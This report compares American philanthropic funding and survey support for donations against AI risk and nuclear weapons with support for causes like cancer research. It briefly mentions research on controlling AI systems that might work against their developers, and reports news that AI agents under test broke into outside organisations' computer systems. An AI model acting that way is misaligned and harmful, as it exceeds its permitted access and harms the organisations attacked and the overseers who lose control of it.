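# Public support for donations against AI risk and nuclear weapons, compared with traditional charitable causes

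## The causes, the donors and the money

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Nuclear risk is the possibility of nuclear war or the spread of nuclear weapons. Both terms also name charitable causes, since foundations and private citizens fund work to make these disasters less likely or less deadly. Writers on philanthropy class both as global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of severe worldwide harm. Existential risks are a narrower class that threatens to end humanity or permanently damage its prospects. Nuclear war does not clearly belong in that class. In its 2023 guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Founders Pledge knew of no scientist modelling nuclear winter (the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause) who claims that direct extinction is likely. The guide does take seriously the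 chance that civilisation would collapse and never properly recover.

In surveys, Americans support donations against AI risk or nuclear weapons much less than donations to traditional causes such as cancer research and mental health, even though they rate nuclear risk as highly important. This gap is easier to understand if we know what AI and nuclear donations fund and who makes them now.

### What a donation buys

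Funding to reduce nuclear risk goes mostly to research, writing, dialogue and advocacy. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* supports applied research, so that detailed proposals are ready when a government is willing to consider them, and it trains technical experts for government posts. It also funds unofficial diplomacy to keep a channel open when governments are not speaking. Academics and retired officials from rival powers meet privately in "Track 2" dialogues, which are called "Track 1.5" when serving officials join. Projects in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) include simulations for testing ways out of a crisis and workshops for journalists. Donors also fund public campaigning, often in small sums. The Prospect Hill Foundation's *2023 Grants*, for example, include $25,000 to the campaign group Global Zero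 for work on preventing nuclear escalation in Ukraine.

Work on AI risk involves more technical research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the field's largest funder, describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Another grant gives more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies, among other things, how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers. Part of such budgets goes on computing power and salaries that can compete for top talent. Coefficient also pays for policy work and for Epoch AI, which gathers public data on AI progress.

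The results of work on AI risk and nuclear weapons are harder to measure than those of a clinic, which can count the patients it treats. Cancer research is also uncertain, and many of its ideas fail, but doctors can eventually test a drug by comparing patients who took it with those who did not. No one can run such a trial on a nuclear war. Founders Pledge's pooled estimate puts the chance of one at about 1 percent a year, while a single expert estimate in the same guide ranges from 0.1 to 10 percent. Founders Pledge admits that "we often simply do not know what would work best" to lower that chance. Some measures might even raise it. Cutting arsenals could upset a stable balance, and preparing to limit a nuclear war could make one look winnable. Researchers on AI risk are somewhat better placed because they can experiment on today's systems, but the catastrophe they worry about has no precedent.

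### Effective giving and effective altruism

Effective giving means choosing charities by evidence or reasoning about how much good each donated dollar does. The best-known example is GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, which reported directing $397 million in a single year to the most cost-effective programmes it could find. Effective givers often reason that a dollar does more for a very poor person than for a rich one, and that mosquito-borne disease is common among the very poor. Insecticide-treated bednets are cheap and easy to distribute in bulk, so they conclude that donors should fund bednets. Lives saved per dollar can't be calculated for nuclear risk, so Founders Pledge only ranks options against one another. If a terrorist bomb might kill 100,000 people and an all-out war a billion, then preventing the war is worth 10,000 times as much, all else equal. However, the two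 may differ greatly in likelihood and in how far a grant could affect them.

Effective altruism is a movement, dating from around 2010, of people who apply this sort of reasoning to their giving and often to their choice of career. Its main concerns are global poverty, farm animals and catastrophic risks. In a discussion under *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a long-standing figure in the movement, said his impression was that AI took more than 60 percent of its resources for catastrophic risk. Researchers connected with effective altruism also produced most of the survey evidence on how the public regards these causes. They have a stake in the subject, so their question wording is worth reading with care, although their main finding, that the public is lukewarm about giving to AI risk, is not favourable to the movement.

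### American giving in 2025

Donors gave an estimated $617.2 billion to US charities in 2025, according to Giving USA's *U.S. charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), which announced the annual estimate by researchers at Indiana University. Living individuals gave $394.2 billion of it, or 64 percent. Foundations gave $117.15 billion, bequests came to $62.19 billion and corporations gave $43.67 billion.

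| Type of recipient | Amount in 2025 | Change from 2024, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | $151.58 billion | +2.4% |
| Human services | $99.50 billion | +5.3% |
| Education | $92.01 billion | +11.7% |
| Gifts to foundations | $79.05 billion | −16.2% |
| Public-society benefit | $72.06 billion | +11.6% |
| Health | $61.43 billion | +6.1% |
| International affairs | $33.02 billion | +4.1% |
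| Arts, culture and humanities | $27.31 billion | +7.5% |
| Environment and animals | $24.57 billion | +11.0% |

The nine lines add up to about $640 billion, more than the total for donors. The two totals differ partly because a donor may claim a gift in one tax year and the charity may record it in another. Giving USA reconciles them with an "unallocated" item.

Giving USA sorts charities by type of organisation, so the table has no line for AI risk or nuclear risk. An arms-control group probably belongs under international affairs. Cause IQ, a seller of charity data, lists 528 grant-receiving organisations under the classification code for international peace and security. Donations to a university laboratory working on AI safety would be counted under education. Cancer research has no line either. A $2 billion pledge by Phil and Penny Knight to Oregon Health & Science University went into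 the education total, according to *Giving USA*, a NonProfit Times news report on the same figures.

As that pledge suggests, the $394.2 billion from individuals includes gifts from billionaires as well as from ordinary donors, who give from household income. The number of donor households is declining, according to Gabe Cooper, vice chair of the foundation that publishes Giving USA, quoted in The NonProfit Times. A record total therefore does not necessarily mean that more people are giving.

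### Nuclear funding and the MacArthur exit

The main source on funding for nuclear issues is a pair of databases. The *Peace and Security Funding Index*, from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, covers grants by private foundations, public charities and community foundations. Its online companion, the Peace and Security Funding Map, also includes US government grants. Around 2022, a user of the forecasting site Manifold posted the question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, planning to settle it with Map data. The question lists yearly totals of $45.9 million in 2016, $72.9 million in 2017, $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. The fall after 2018 may be partly due to late reporting by funders, which usually leaves the newest years in such a database the least complete.

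The 2017 figure shows how uncertain these numbers are. The *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) counts only $48.1 million for nuclear issues that year, across 203 grants. Late reports or government money could account for the $25 million difference. Some of the Map's totals do seem to include government money. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*, a 2022 opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, cites the Map for the claim that nuclear issues drew less than 1 percent of the previous year's peace and security funding. In the Index, which covers only foundations, the share for 2017 was 11 percent. So wide a gap makes sense only if the total used for the smaller share includes far more than foundation grants.

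Alexandra Toma, who led the funders' association behind the Index, gave a steadier figure of about $47 million a year from private philanthropy in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022). She attributed about $15 million of that to one donor, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation.

MacArthur had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. In 2015 it made the subject one of its "big bets", time-limited programmes that each pursued one ambitious goal. This one aimed to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. An evaluation in February 2021 found no route to the intended results in the time left. Valerie Chang, a MacArthur managing director, told Inside Philanthropy in *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the foundation's investments "did not offer a line of sight"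 to the goal. MacArthur's decision to leave the field became widely known in July 2021. The Arms Control Association, which received $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget from MacArthur, praised the foundation's record in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* but found it "puzzling" that the board had not set a more reachable goal.

Estimates of MacArthur's earlier giving differ slightly. The MacArthur Foundation's *Remaining Hopeful Amid Global Security Challenges* (2024) reports just over $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. Inside Philanthropy reports around $20 million a year, and Toma's $15 million is an average over 2014 to 2020. MacArthur then spent a further $30 million as it withdrew, much of it on continuing dialogues between nuclear powers, and made the last payments at the end of 2023.

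Toma expected new donors to fill most of the funding gap, with Longview alone planning to give around $10 million a year. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, along with its charitable arm, the Future Fund. According to *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, the Future Fund was to have supplied that $10 million a year, and Longview had only about $500,000 to allocate to nuclear policy in 2023. Founders Pledge later estimated the whole field's funding at about $30 million a year. This appears to be Toma's $47 million minus MacArthur's share, not a new count of grants. Todd repeated the figure in 2024, qualifying it with "perhaps".

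For the years since, there are only announcements, with no annual total. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million and described Carnegie as the largest private funder in the area. The fund's first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) reported awards totalling $5.44 million to 12 of them. On the same day, Carnegie announced $8.2 million of its own for 20 organisations. Adding these sums would mix one-year and multi-year money and might count some of it twice, so $30 million remains a rough guess for current funding.

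### AI safety funding

Funding for AI safety, by contrast, has grown. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Its grant to Resolution is 100 times the Arms Control Association's 2021 annual budget.

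The best available estimate of funding for the field as a whole comes from adding up the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026. Its figures for 2025 total about $540 million, including $400 million from Coefficient, $60 million from Longview, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. The Bulletin derived its Coefficient figure from public grant listings, and using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million lowers the total to about $490 million. With either figure, Coefficient supplies more than 70 percent of the total, and the four funders together supply more than 95 percent. The total covers only the grantmaking on the list, so it excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and it can count a dollar twice when one grantmaker passes it to another.

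The Bulletin's projections for 2026 total nearly $1.8 billion. Much of the increase is guesswork. For example, the compiler doubled Longview's grants for half a year. Another $250 million of the increase would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. The Bulletin lists the foundation at $0 for 2025.

These institutions depend on a few fortunes. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, although Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors that year across all its causes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Todd argued that a billion dollars in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. A commenter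 replied that this could hold only if the big funder was choosing its grants badly. Todd answered that the funder had some $20 billion to allocate over time, so a second set of judgements would be worth $2 billion if it improved decisions by only 10 percent. He added that dependence on one funder was a single point of failure. The nuclear field had recently experienced this problem.

Donors who worry about human extinction have done little to make up the nuclear field's losses. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, estimated that $29.4 million of $34.2 million went to AI and about $161,000 to all catastrophic risks other than AI and biological ones. Based on the rough totals above, philanthropy now spends more than ten times as much on AI safety as on nuclear issues.

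### What ordinary donors give

There is no comparable figure for gifts by ordinary donors to either cause. Giving USA has no line for them, the Funding Index covers institutions, and the Bulletin lists grantmakers. Such gifts exist, since the Arms Control Association's article on MacArthur ends by asking readers for money. Some are also counted in the institutional totals, because the Index includes grants by public charities, which raise money from the public and can pass a household's gift on as a grant. No one can separate these gifts from the rest using the published figures.

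The sizes of the two fields are therefore very weak evidence of public opinion. A few boards and billionaires could multiply spending on AI safety, and one board could withdraw about a third of the private money for nuclear issues, without any change in what the public wanted. Surveys are more direct evidence, but they measure attitudes towards giving and cannot be checked against a national record of household donations.

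## What the surveys found about importance and donation support

The fullest evidence on how Americans regard giving to these causes comes from Pulse, a repeated survey by Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that advises charities and funders. The report on the first wave, *Pulse*, draws on responses from 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded that wave. For the second wave, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 people between February and April 2025.

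### How Pulse worked

The first wave drew its respondents from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for a reward and are not a random sample of the country. Rethink Priorities set quotas so that the mix of ages, incomes, regions and parties would roughly match the country's. It also hid the subject until people had entered the survey, so that those with a special interest in charity could not seek it out. The results exclude 3,144 of the 8,034 people who began the first wave, because they gave up or failed checks for inattention, fraud and automated answers.

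Rethink Priorities then corrected the remaining answers with a method called poststratification. The analysts fit a statistical model of how answers vary with age, sex, income, education, race, state and party. They used it to predict the average answer of each kind of person, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree and a middling income in Ohio, and then averaged these predictions in proportion to how many such people live in the country. If graduates make up half the sample but a third of the population, they get a third of the weight. The correction works only for traits in the model. If panel members differ from the public in some other way, such as being more comfortable with technology, that difference remains in the results.

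Respondents saw ten causes, each with a brief description or example: cancer research, mental health, civil rights, nuclear weapons, global health and development, pandemic preparedness, existential risk, AI risk, climate change and farmed animal welfare. The list overlaps a little, because it includes both existential risk and particular dangers that people often class as existential risks.

Each respondent rated either the importance of the causes or their support for donations to them. In the first wave, 40 percent rated importance and 60 percent rated support. In the second, Rethink Priorities randomly assigned 2,773 people to rate importance and 2,835 to rate support. The importance group read that governments, charities, philanthropists, companies and individuals all make choices about which issues matter, then rated how important each cause was as one of the "issues to be tackled in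 the world". The other group indicated how far they "support or oppose charitable donors giving money" to each cause. The support question was specifically about charity, but a respondent could call nuclear weapons extremely important while thinking only of what governments should do.

### The ratings

These are the average ratings from the second wave for the causes that matter most here.

| Cause | Importance rating (out of 10) | Donation support (−3 to +3) |
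|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | 8.9 | +2.4 |
| Mental health | 8.6 | +2.2 |
| Nuclear weapons | 8.3 | +1.1 |
| AI risk | between 7.4 and 8.3 | +1.1 |
| Farmed animal welfare | 7.4 | at least +1.1 |
| Climate change | 7.4 | at least +1.1 |

Nuclear weapons and AI risk had the lowest donation support of all ten causes, though +1.1 is still on the approving side of neutral. In *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?*, a summary for Rethink Priorities, Jacomassi noted that the public dismissed none of the causes outright. The importance ratings are bunched towards the top of the scale, with only 1.5 points between the highest and the lowest. Respondents can call every cause important without giving anything up, and many evidently do, so the order of the causes is more informative than any one score.

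Averages do not show how many people put one cause above another, so Rethink Priorities used the probability of superiority, the estimated chance that a US adult would rate cause A higher than cause B. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means neither cause is favored. In the first wave, the figure for donations to cancer research against donations to global health and development was about 0.69, meaning that about 69 in every 100 adults would be more supportive of giving to cancer research.

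### Nuclear weapons break the pattern

For most causes on the list, the more important people think a cause is, the more they support donations to it. Nuclear weapons are the exception. In the second wave, they ranked fourth in importance, tied with civil rights when scores are rounded to one decimal place, but tied for last in donation support.

A rough calculation indicates the size of this gap between importance and support. Cancer research scored 8.9 for importance and 2.4 for donation support. Climate change and farmed animal welfare scored 7.4 for importance and at least 1.1 for donation support, since no cause scored lower. On a straight line between those two points, a cause with nuclear weapons' importance rating of 8.3 would score about 1.9 for donation support. Nuclear weapons scored 1.1, a shortfall of 0.8, which is more than half the difference between the best and worst supported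 causes on the list.

AI risk shows no comparable gap between importance and donation support. In the first wave, it ranked in the bottom half of the list for importance, along with pandemic preparedness, existential risk and farmed animal welfare, and the order hardly changed in the second. Its low donation support is roughly what one would expect from that ranking. There may still be a small shortfall, because people in the first wave rated farmed animal welfare as less important than AI risk but supported donations to it slightly more. That result could equally mean that farmed animal welfare gets more support than expected. When Rethink Priorities plotted importance against support for all ten causes, it singled out only nuclear weapons as an outlier.

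Support for donations scored +1.1 for both nuclear weapons and AI risk, but the two results need different explanations. People see nuclear weapons as a serious problem, so it is unclear why they are lukewarm about donations to reduce the danger. They rated AI risk as less important, which may account for most of the low support for donations but leaves open why they don't rate it higher.

### Changes over time and between parties

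Rethink Priorities found no reliable change in either rating for any of the ten causes between the two waves, even though Donald Trump returned to the presidency in the meantime and made deep cuts to foreign aid. Civil rights passed nuclear weapons to rank third for importance, but both stayed at about 8.3. Global health and development fell the most. Republicans rated its importance 0.25 points lower and independents 0.11 points lower, but the overall fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

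This stability makes it very unlikely that the nuclear gap was a fluke of one sample. It is much weaker evidence that the questions were good, because a misleading question will usually mislead a second group in the same way.

Party differences matter mainly for interpreting the averages. In the first wave, Democrats rated the importance of climate change at 8.7 and Republicans rated it at 5.8, so its low average reflects partisan disagreement more than general indifference. Cancer research scored between 8.9 and 9.0 among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The parties' ratings of AI risk were also fairly close in both waves, so opposition from one party does not explain its modest rating. Rethink Priorities did not identify nuclear weapons as an especially divisive cause.

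### How much of the gap could the survey itself have produced?

Donation support cannot be used to forecast what a charity would raise, because a respondent could admire people who fund nuclear diplomacy and never give to it. Rethink Priorities estimated from the first wave that only 54 percent of US adults had given to any charity in the past year, so many of the people rating donations presumably make none. The nuclear gap therefore shows only what people approve of. The gap in actual donations might well be wider, because a respondent can support all ten causes at once, while a household usually has to choose, and a cause with mild approval could easily get nothing.

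Random assignment reduces the problem of comparing separate groups, because it makes them alike on average, apart from chance differences. With 2,835 people rating donation support, a simple random sample would have a margin of error of only about 0.1 points, even if opinion were as divided as the scale allows. Poststratification complicates that calculation, but it is hard to see how it could produce a gap of 0.8 points. Using separate groups also has an advantage, since someone who had just called nuclear weapons a top issue might feel obliged to support donations to be consistent.

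Pulse cannot show whether the people most concerned about nuclear weapons are the ones who hesitate over donations. An average of +1.1 could also mean either that almost everyone is mildly in favour or that many people are keen supporters and a sizeable block is opposed. The difference matters to a charity because mild supporters may only need to be asked, while opponents have to be persuaded.

The two scales also differ, since the importance scale runs from "not at all important" to "extremely important", while the support scale has outright opposition at one end. People may use these scales differently, so subtracting one score from the other would be a mistake. But a general reluctance to use the top of the support scale should lower the scores of all ten causes, not just one. Stretching or shifting either scale also wouldn't change the order of the averages, so nuclear weapons would still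 be near the top for importance and at the bottom for support. The estimate of 0.8 depends more on how people use the scales, because it assumes that support rises linearly with importance.

Wording is a more serious worry. Respondents were reacting to a name and a short description, and Rethink Priorities warns that other descriptions could have produced substantially different ratings. For example, mental health far outscored global health, probably in part because its description mentioned access to care in the United States. In a separate experiment, Rethink Priorities found that Americans generally liked causes less when it described them in more controversial terms, which for AI risk meant mentioning human extinction. The size of the effect varied a great deal from cause to cause, and the experiment did not include nuclear weapons.

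An off-putting description of AI risk would probably lower both its importance rating and its donation support, so it could make the cause look less popular than a better description would without creating a gap between the two ratings. Wording could explain the gap for nuclear weapons only if it reduced donation support without changing the importance rating.

The name "nuclear weapons" might lower support for donations even among people who agree the issue is important, because giving money to nuclear weapons sounds like paying for warheads. The accompanying description should have prevented this misunderstanding, but some people skim. If support would otherwise have averaged 1.9, and everyone who misread the question answered −3, about one respondent in six would have had to misread it to bring the average down to 1.1. That seems too many for a survey that screens out inattentive people.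 One in twenty is easier to believe, and would account for about a quarter of a point, or nearly a third of the gap. Asking about donations to "preventing nuclear war" instead would be an easy way to test this.

Unrepresentative panels are a less likely cause of the gap, because importance and support ratings came from people recruited in the same way. To explain the gap, panel members would need to be unusually unsupportive of nuclear donations while holding typical views on the importance of nuclear weapons. This is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it. The panels are a bigger concern for how high or low the scores are, especially for AI risk, where familiarity with technology could plausibly affect opinion in either direction.

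The two questions also differ in that the importance question involves governments and the support question does not. If Americans think of nuclear weapons as a job for governments, they could sincerely rate the issue as important and still be less supportive of donations. The gap would then be real, but it would reflect an opinion about who should act. Rethink Priorities instead suspects that people don't know of donation opportunities that could make a difference. The averages are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both.

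### Which dangers come to mind

Pulse presents people with a list of causes, so they may rate a problem they had never thought about. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), a poll by two of the Pulse researchers, avoided this by using an open-ended question. It asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. The polling firm YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but let people choose up to three threats from a list.

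| Threat | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The nuclear category in the 2024 poll included other weapons of mass destruction, while YouGov's option was nuclear war. Many people in 2024 also wrote something like "world war", which the researchers counted separately. When they combined all kinds of war with weapons of mass destruction, the figure rose to 75 percent. The 42 percent figure therefore probably understates how many people were thinking at least partly of nuclear war.

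The share of people who chose AI from YouGov's list was almost twice the share who named it without a list. This is more striking because most of YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen only two threats, which would tend to lower every percentage. Elsey and Moss tentatively suggest that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. The unprompted figure is also low outside Britain. Elsey and Moss cite a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, in which about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch people named AI in answer to an open question.

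These results are only loosely consistent with the higher importance rating that nuclear weapons received in Pulse. Climate change was the threat named most often in Britain but tied for the lowest importance rating in the United States, so the threats people name are not a reliable guide to how they would rate a cause. The poll also didn't measure how likely people thought their three answers were. Someone who was certain that AI would end humanity counted the same as someone who added it to fill the last space. Rethink Priorities asked for a probability in an earlier American survey, and the median answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. Many people evidently see some danger from AI even though it isn't among the first threats they think of.

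### Worry about AI since 2023

People have had more reason in recent years to change their minds about AI than about nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities began tracking opinion about AI in April 2023 with a poll of 2,444 US adults. It repeated one question in both waves of Pulse, asking how much people worry about AI's impact on their lives and on society.

| Amount of worry | April 2023 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
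|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot or nearly all the time | about 8% | 14% | about 15% |

Most of the increase in worry about AI came before the first wave of Pulse. Rethink Priorities estimated a 59 percent probability that an American in early 2025 would report more worry than one in April 2023. Compared with the summer of 2024, the probability was 51 percent, which is close to even. Worry was higher among women and people with lower incomes, and somewhat higher among Democrats. The income pattern makes fundraising harder, since the people who worry most about AI tend to have less to give.

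People can think something is dangerous without worrying about it from day to day. In the second wave, agreement that AI poses a significant danger to humanity averaged +1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement with a statement about more immediate harms, such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, averaged slightly higher, at +1.4. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other, so the public does not seem to divide into separate camps as some campaigners have. A poll showing "concern about AI" may therefore also be measuring worries that have little to do with catastrophe.

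Rethink Priorities planned a third wave of Pulse for later in 2025, but no cause ratings from it appear to be public, so the latest figures on donation support are about a year and a half old. They predate the news in July 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. In its second-wave report, Rethink Priorities said it would expect a major AI-related event to affect levels of worry.

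Other polls suggest that Americans were becoming warier even before those incidents. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults that ended on 2 April, 54 percent felt cautious about advances in AI and 47 percent felt concerned; respondents could choose several answers. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people in late June and reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern has grown over the years and is still rising among the young. The trend looks less steady in polling by Gallup (2026) with Bentley University, in which attitudes to AI improved for two years and then became less positive in 2026. That improvement is hard to reconcile with the rise in worry that Rethink Priorities recorded between 2023 and 2024, but the polls asked different questions, so people may have become both more positive about AI in general and more worried about it.

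A poll from August covers the period after the incidents. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans were worried about AI and that 30 percent were angry about it, up from 19 percent in late 2024. Because the comparison covers nearly two years, it can't show how much of the increase the summer's events caused. Respondents also preferred strict regulation of AI to minimal regulation, by 59 percent to 25 percent.

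These results concern feelings and regulation, so they don't show whether support for donations has risen. If AI risk follows the pattern of most causes in Pulse, support for giving should rise with concern. But AI risk could instead resemble nuclear weapons, in which case people might come to see AI as one of the world's most important problems and remain lukewarm about donating to reduce the danger.

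## The view that people do not know where to give

Rethink Priorities suspects that support for donations against nuclear weapons falls short of the importance people give the issue because people want someone to reduce the danger but have never heard of a donation that would help. If so, charities should be able to close the gap fairly cheaply, mainly by telling people that they exist.

### How the explanation changed between reports

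Rethink Priorities gave a slightly different explanation in its 2024 report, writing that people may understandably feel there is "little opportunity or likelihood of success" in donations to prevent nuclear war or proliferation. A footnote added, though, that Founders Pledge and Longview were looking for effective ways to reduce the risk. A forum summary of the same results, *Pulse 2024*, said that people "may doubt or not be aware of viable opportunities".

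By 2025, Rethink Priorities no longer expressed this doubt and suspected that people were "not aware of donation opportunities related to nuclear risk that could make a difference". Jacomassi was more confident, writing that the gap "probably" reflects this lack of awareness rather than opposition to the cause.

No new evidence supported the change. The ratings were nearly the same in both waves, and neither wave tested the explanation. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* lists awareness of effective altruism and related organisations among its topics, but not awareness of ways to donate to reduce nuclear risk.

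The change matters because a description of a nuclear charity might win support from someone who has never heard of one, but it won't persuade someone who knows of several and thinks them futile. The 2025 wording blurs this distinction a little, since someone could know of a charity and still not believe that it "could make a difference".

### What Americans know about charities

The best case for the awareness explanation starts with how people choose charities. Just over half of US adults reported a donation in the past year, but in a Rethink Priorities survey, only about 2 percent of donors said they had used a charity evaluator and could name a real one. Nearly all of them named Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, and only two respondents named GiveWell. Most donors presumably give to charities that they already know or that ask them for money.

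Nuclear charities are badly placed to reach people who do not know where to give. Foundations supply much of their income, so they have more reason to write grant proposals than to advertise to households. Someone whose relative has had cancer has probably come across a cancer charity, but few people ever have a personal reason to look up an arms-control group.

People might also hear about nuclear or AI charities through effective altruism, but hardly anyone has heard of it. In both waves, about 12 percent of adults picked it from a list of terms as one they knew, but 8 percent also claimed to know "Globally neutral advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had invented. Many respondents evidently recognised the separate words and assumed they had heard the phrase.

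The invented term shows that people over-claim, but the researchers could not simply subtract 8 from 12, because people falsely claim to know some names more often than others. Only 5 percent claimed to know "longtermism", a real term for concern about the far future, which is fewer than claimed to know the fake one. Instead, Rethink Priorities asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it in their own words. A trained coder and an AI model judged the explanations separately, and the researchers reviewed any disagreements. Copied definitions did not count. Between 1 and 2 percent of adults really knew the term by a lenient standard, and less than 1 percent by a strict one. The researchers also used the invented names to remove careless respondents, such as those who repeatedly claimed to know things that do not exist.

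There was no such follow-up for most organisations, so the figures Rethink Priorities reported from the second wave are probably too high, especially for obscure organisations.

| Organisation | Share of US adults who claimed to know it, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| FTX | 16% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 4% |
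| Giving What We Can, which promotes pledges to donate | under 3% |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | about 1% |

The published discussion of these results includes no recognition figure for any charity that works mainly on nuclear weapons or AI safety. Probably few people know one, since only 4 percent recognized the largest funder of AI safety. Although 62 percent recognized OpenAI, people can know the company behind ChatGPT without knowing where to donate to make AI safer.

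Some evidence also suggests that people like unfamiliar ideas about giving once they hear them. Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to respondents who had not known of it, and 57 percent reacted positively, 36 percent neutrally and 7 percent negatively. But the description was flattering, since it referred to using evidence to find the best ways of doing good. It also mentioned AI but not nuclear weapons.

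These findings make it plausible that few Americans could name a nuclear charity, but they explain the gap much less well. The same people who had never used a charity evaluator or heard of effective altruism warmly supported donations to cancer research. Lack of knowledge could explain the low score for nuclear weapons only if people knew less about nuclear charities than about charities for other causes, and if this lowered their approval. Pulse did not measure either condition.

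### What donors do with better information

Psychologists have tested more directly whether ignorance affects giving, mostly with charities that work on global poverty. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness*, asked 168 Americans to imagine that the most cost-effective charity for the world's poorest people had saved a certain number of lives with $1,000. They then asked how much an average charity would need to save as many. The median answer was $1,500, which implies that the best charity is only 1.5 times as effective as the average one. The median estimate among students at Oxford was 2 times.

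The researchers then asked 45 experts in fields such as health economics and charity evaluation a similar question. The experts' median answer was 100 times. The middle half of their answers ranged from 14 to 200, and even 14 is far above what most of the public said.

Such a low estimate gives people little reason to compare charities. It implies that $100 given to an average charity does as much good as $67 given to the best one, which is a tolerable loss for a donor who prefers the average charity. Experts' estimates imply that the same $100 does as much good as $1 given to the best charity.

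In a further experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked 423 Americans how they would divide an imaginary $100 between a top charity and an average one, after telling some of them how much more effective the top charity was. Participants could give everything to the top charity or split the money 60 to 40. Of those given no information about the difference, 37 percent gave everything to the top charity, compared with 38 percent of those told it was 1.5 times as effective and 56 percent of those told it was 100 times as effective. Learning of a hundredfold difference therefore changed many choices, but more than two in five of the participants told about it still split the money.

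Both charities in that experiment handed out medicine for mosquito-borne infections in an African town. The evidence was mixed when Caviola and colleagues tested comparisons between charities for quite different causes. Those comparisons are harder, and they are the ones that matter for nuclear weapons, where a donor might be choosing between arms control and cancer research.

Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow also ran experiments to separate two reasons why people give to a less effective charity: they don't know that another is better, or they prefer the less effective one anyway. They showed 404 Americans six pairs of charities. One pair compared a local health charity with a foreign one, and another compared disaster relief with work on recurring diseases. A random half of the participants read an explanation of which option does more good and why. The researchers asked some participants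 where they would give and others which option they thought more effective.

The explanation moved answers towards the more effective charity in all six pairs. It also seems to have helped people act on their own aims. Among participants who had read it, those who most wanted to do the greatest good tended to make the most effective choices, with a correlation of 0.52. Among those who had not read it, there was no such tendency, and perhaps a slight opposite one. But participants were always more willing to call a charity more effective than to say they would give to it, so preference also mattered. In a second version with 199 people, those who had read the explanation still favoured the local charity on average, even though they accepted that the foreign one would save more lives.

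One pair, a little closer to nuclear risk, consisted of a charity certain to save some lives and another that would save more on average but might achieve nothing. In the second version, uninformed participants leaned towards the safe charity and informed ones towards the risky one. However, participants trusted the experts' research less for this pair than for any other, and those who trusted it more were much more likely to choose the risky charity. A nuclear charity would find that trust harder to earn because it can't calculate how many lives it expects to save.

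The most realistic of these experiments let 297 participants choose any charity in the world to receive an imaginary $1,000. About half of them read that a few charities are far more effective than the rest and got a link to GiveWell's recommendations. Five researchers on charity effectiveness then judged the choices. They rated the chosen charity as highly effective for none of the 141 uninformed participants and for 63 of the 156 informed participants (40 percent). All five judges were involved in effective altruism, so the result partly measures agreement with that movement, but the effect is large for a short text and a link.

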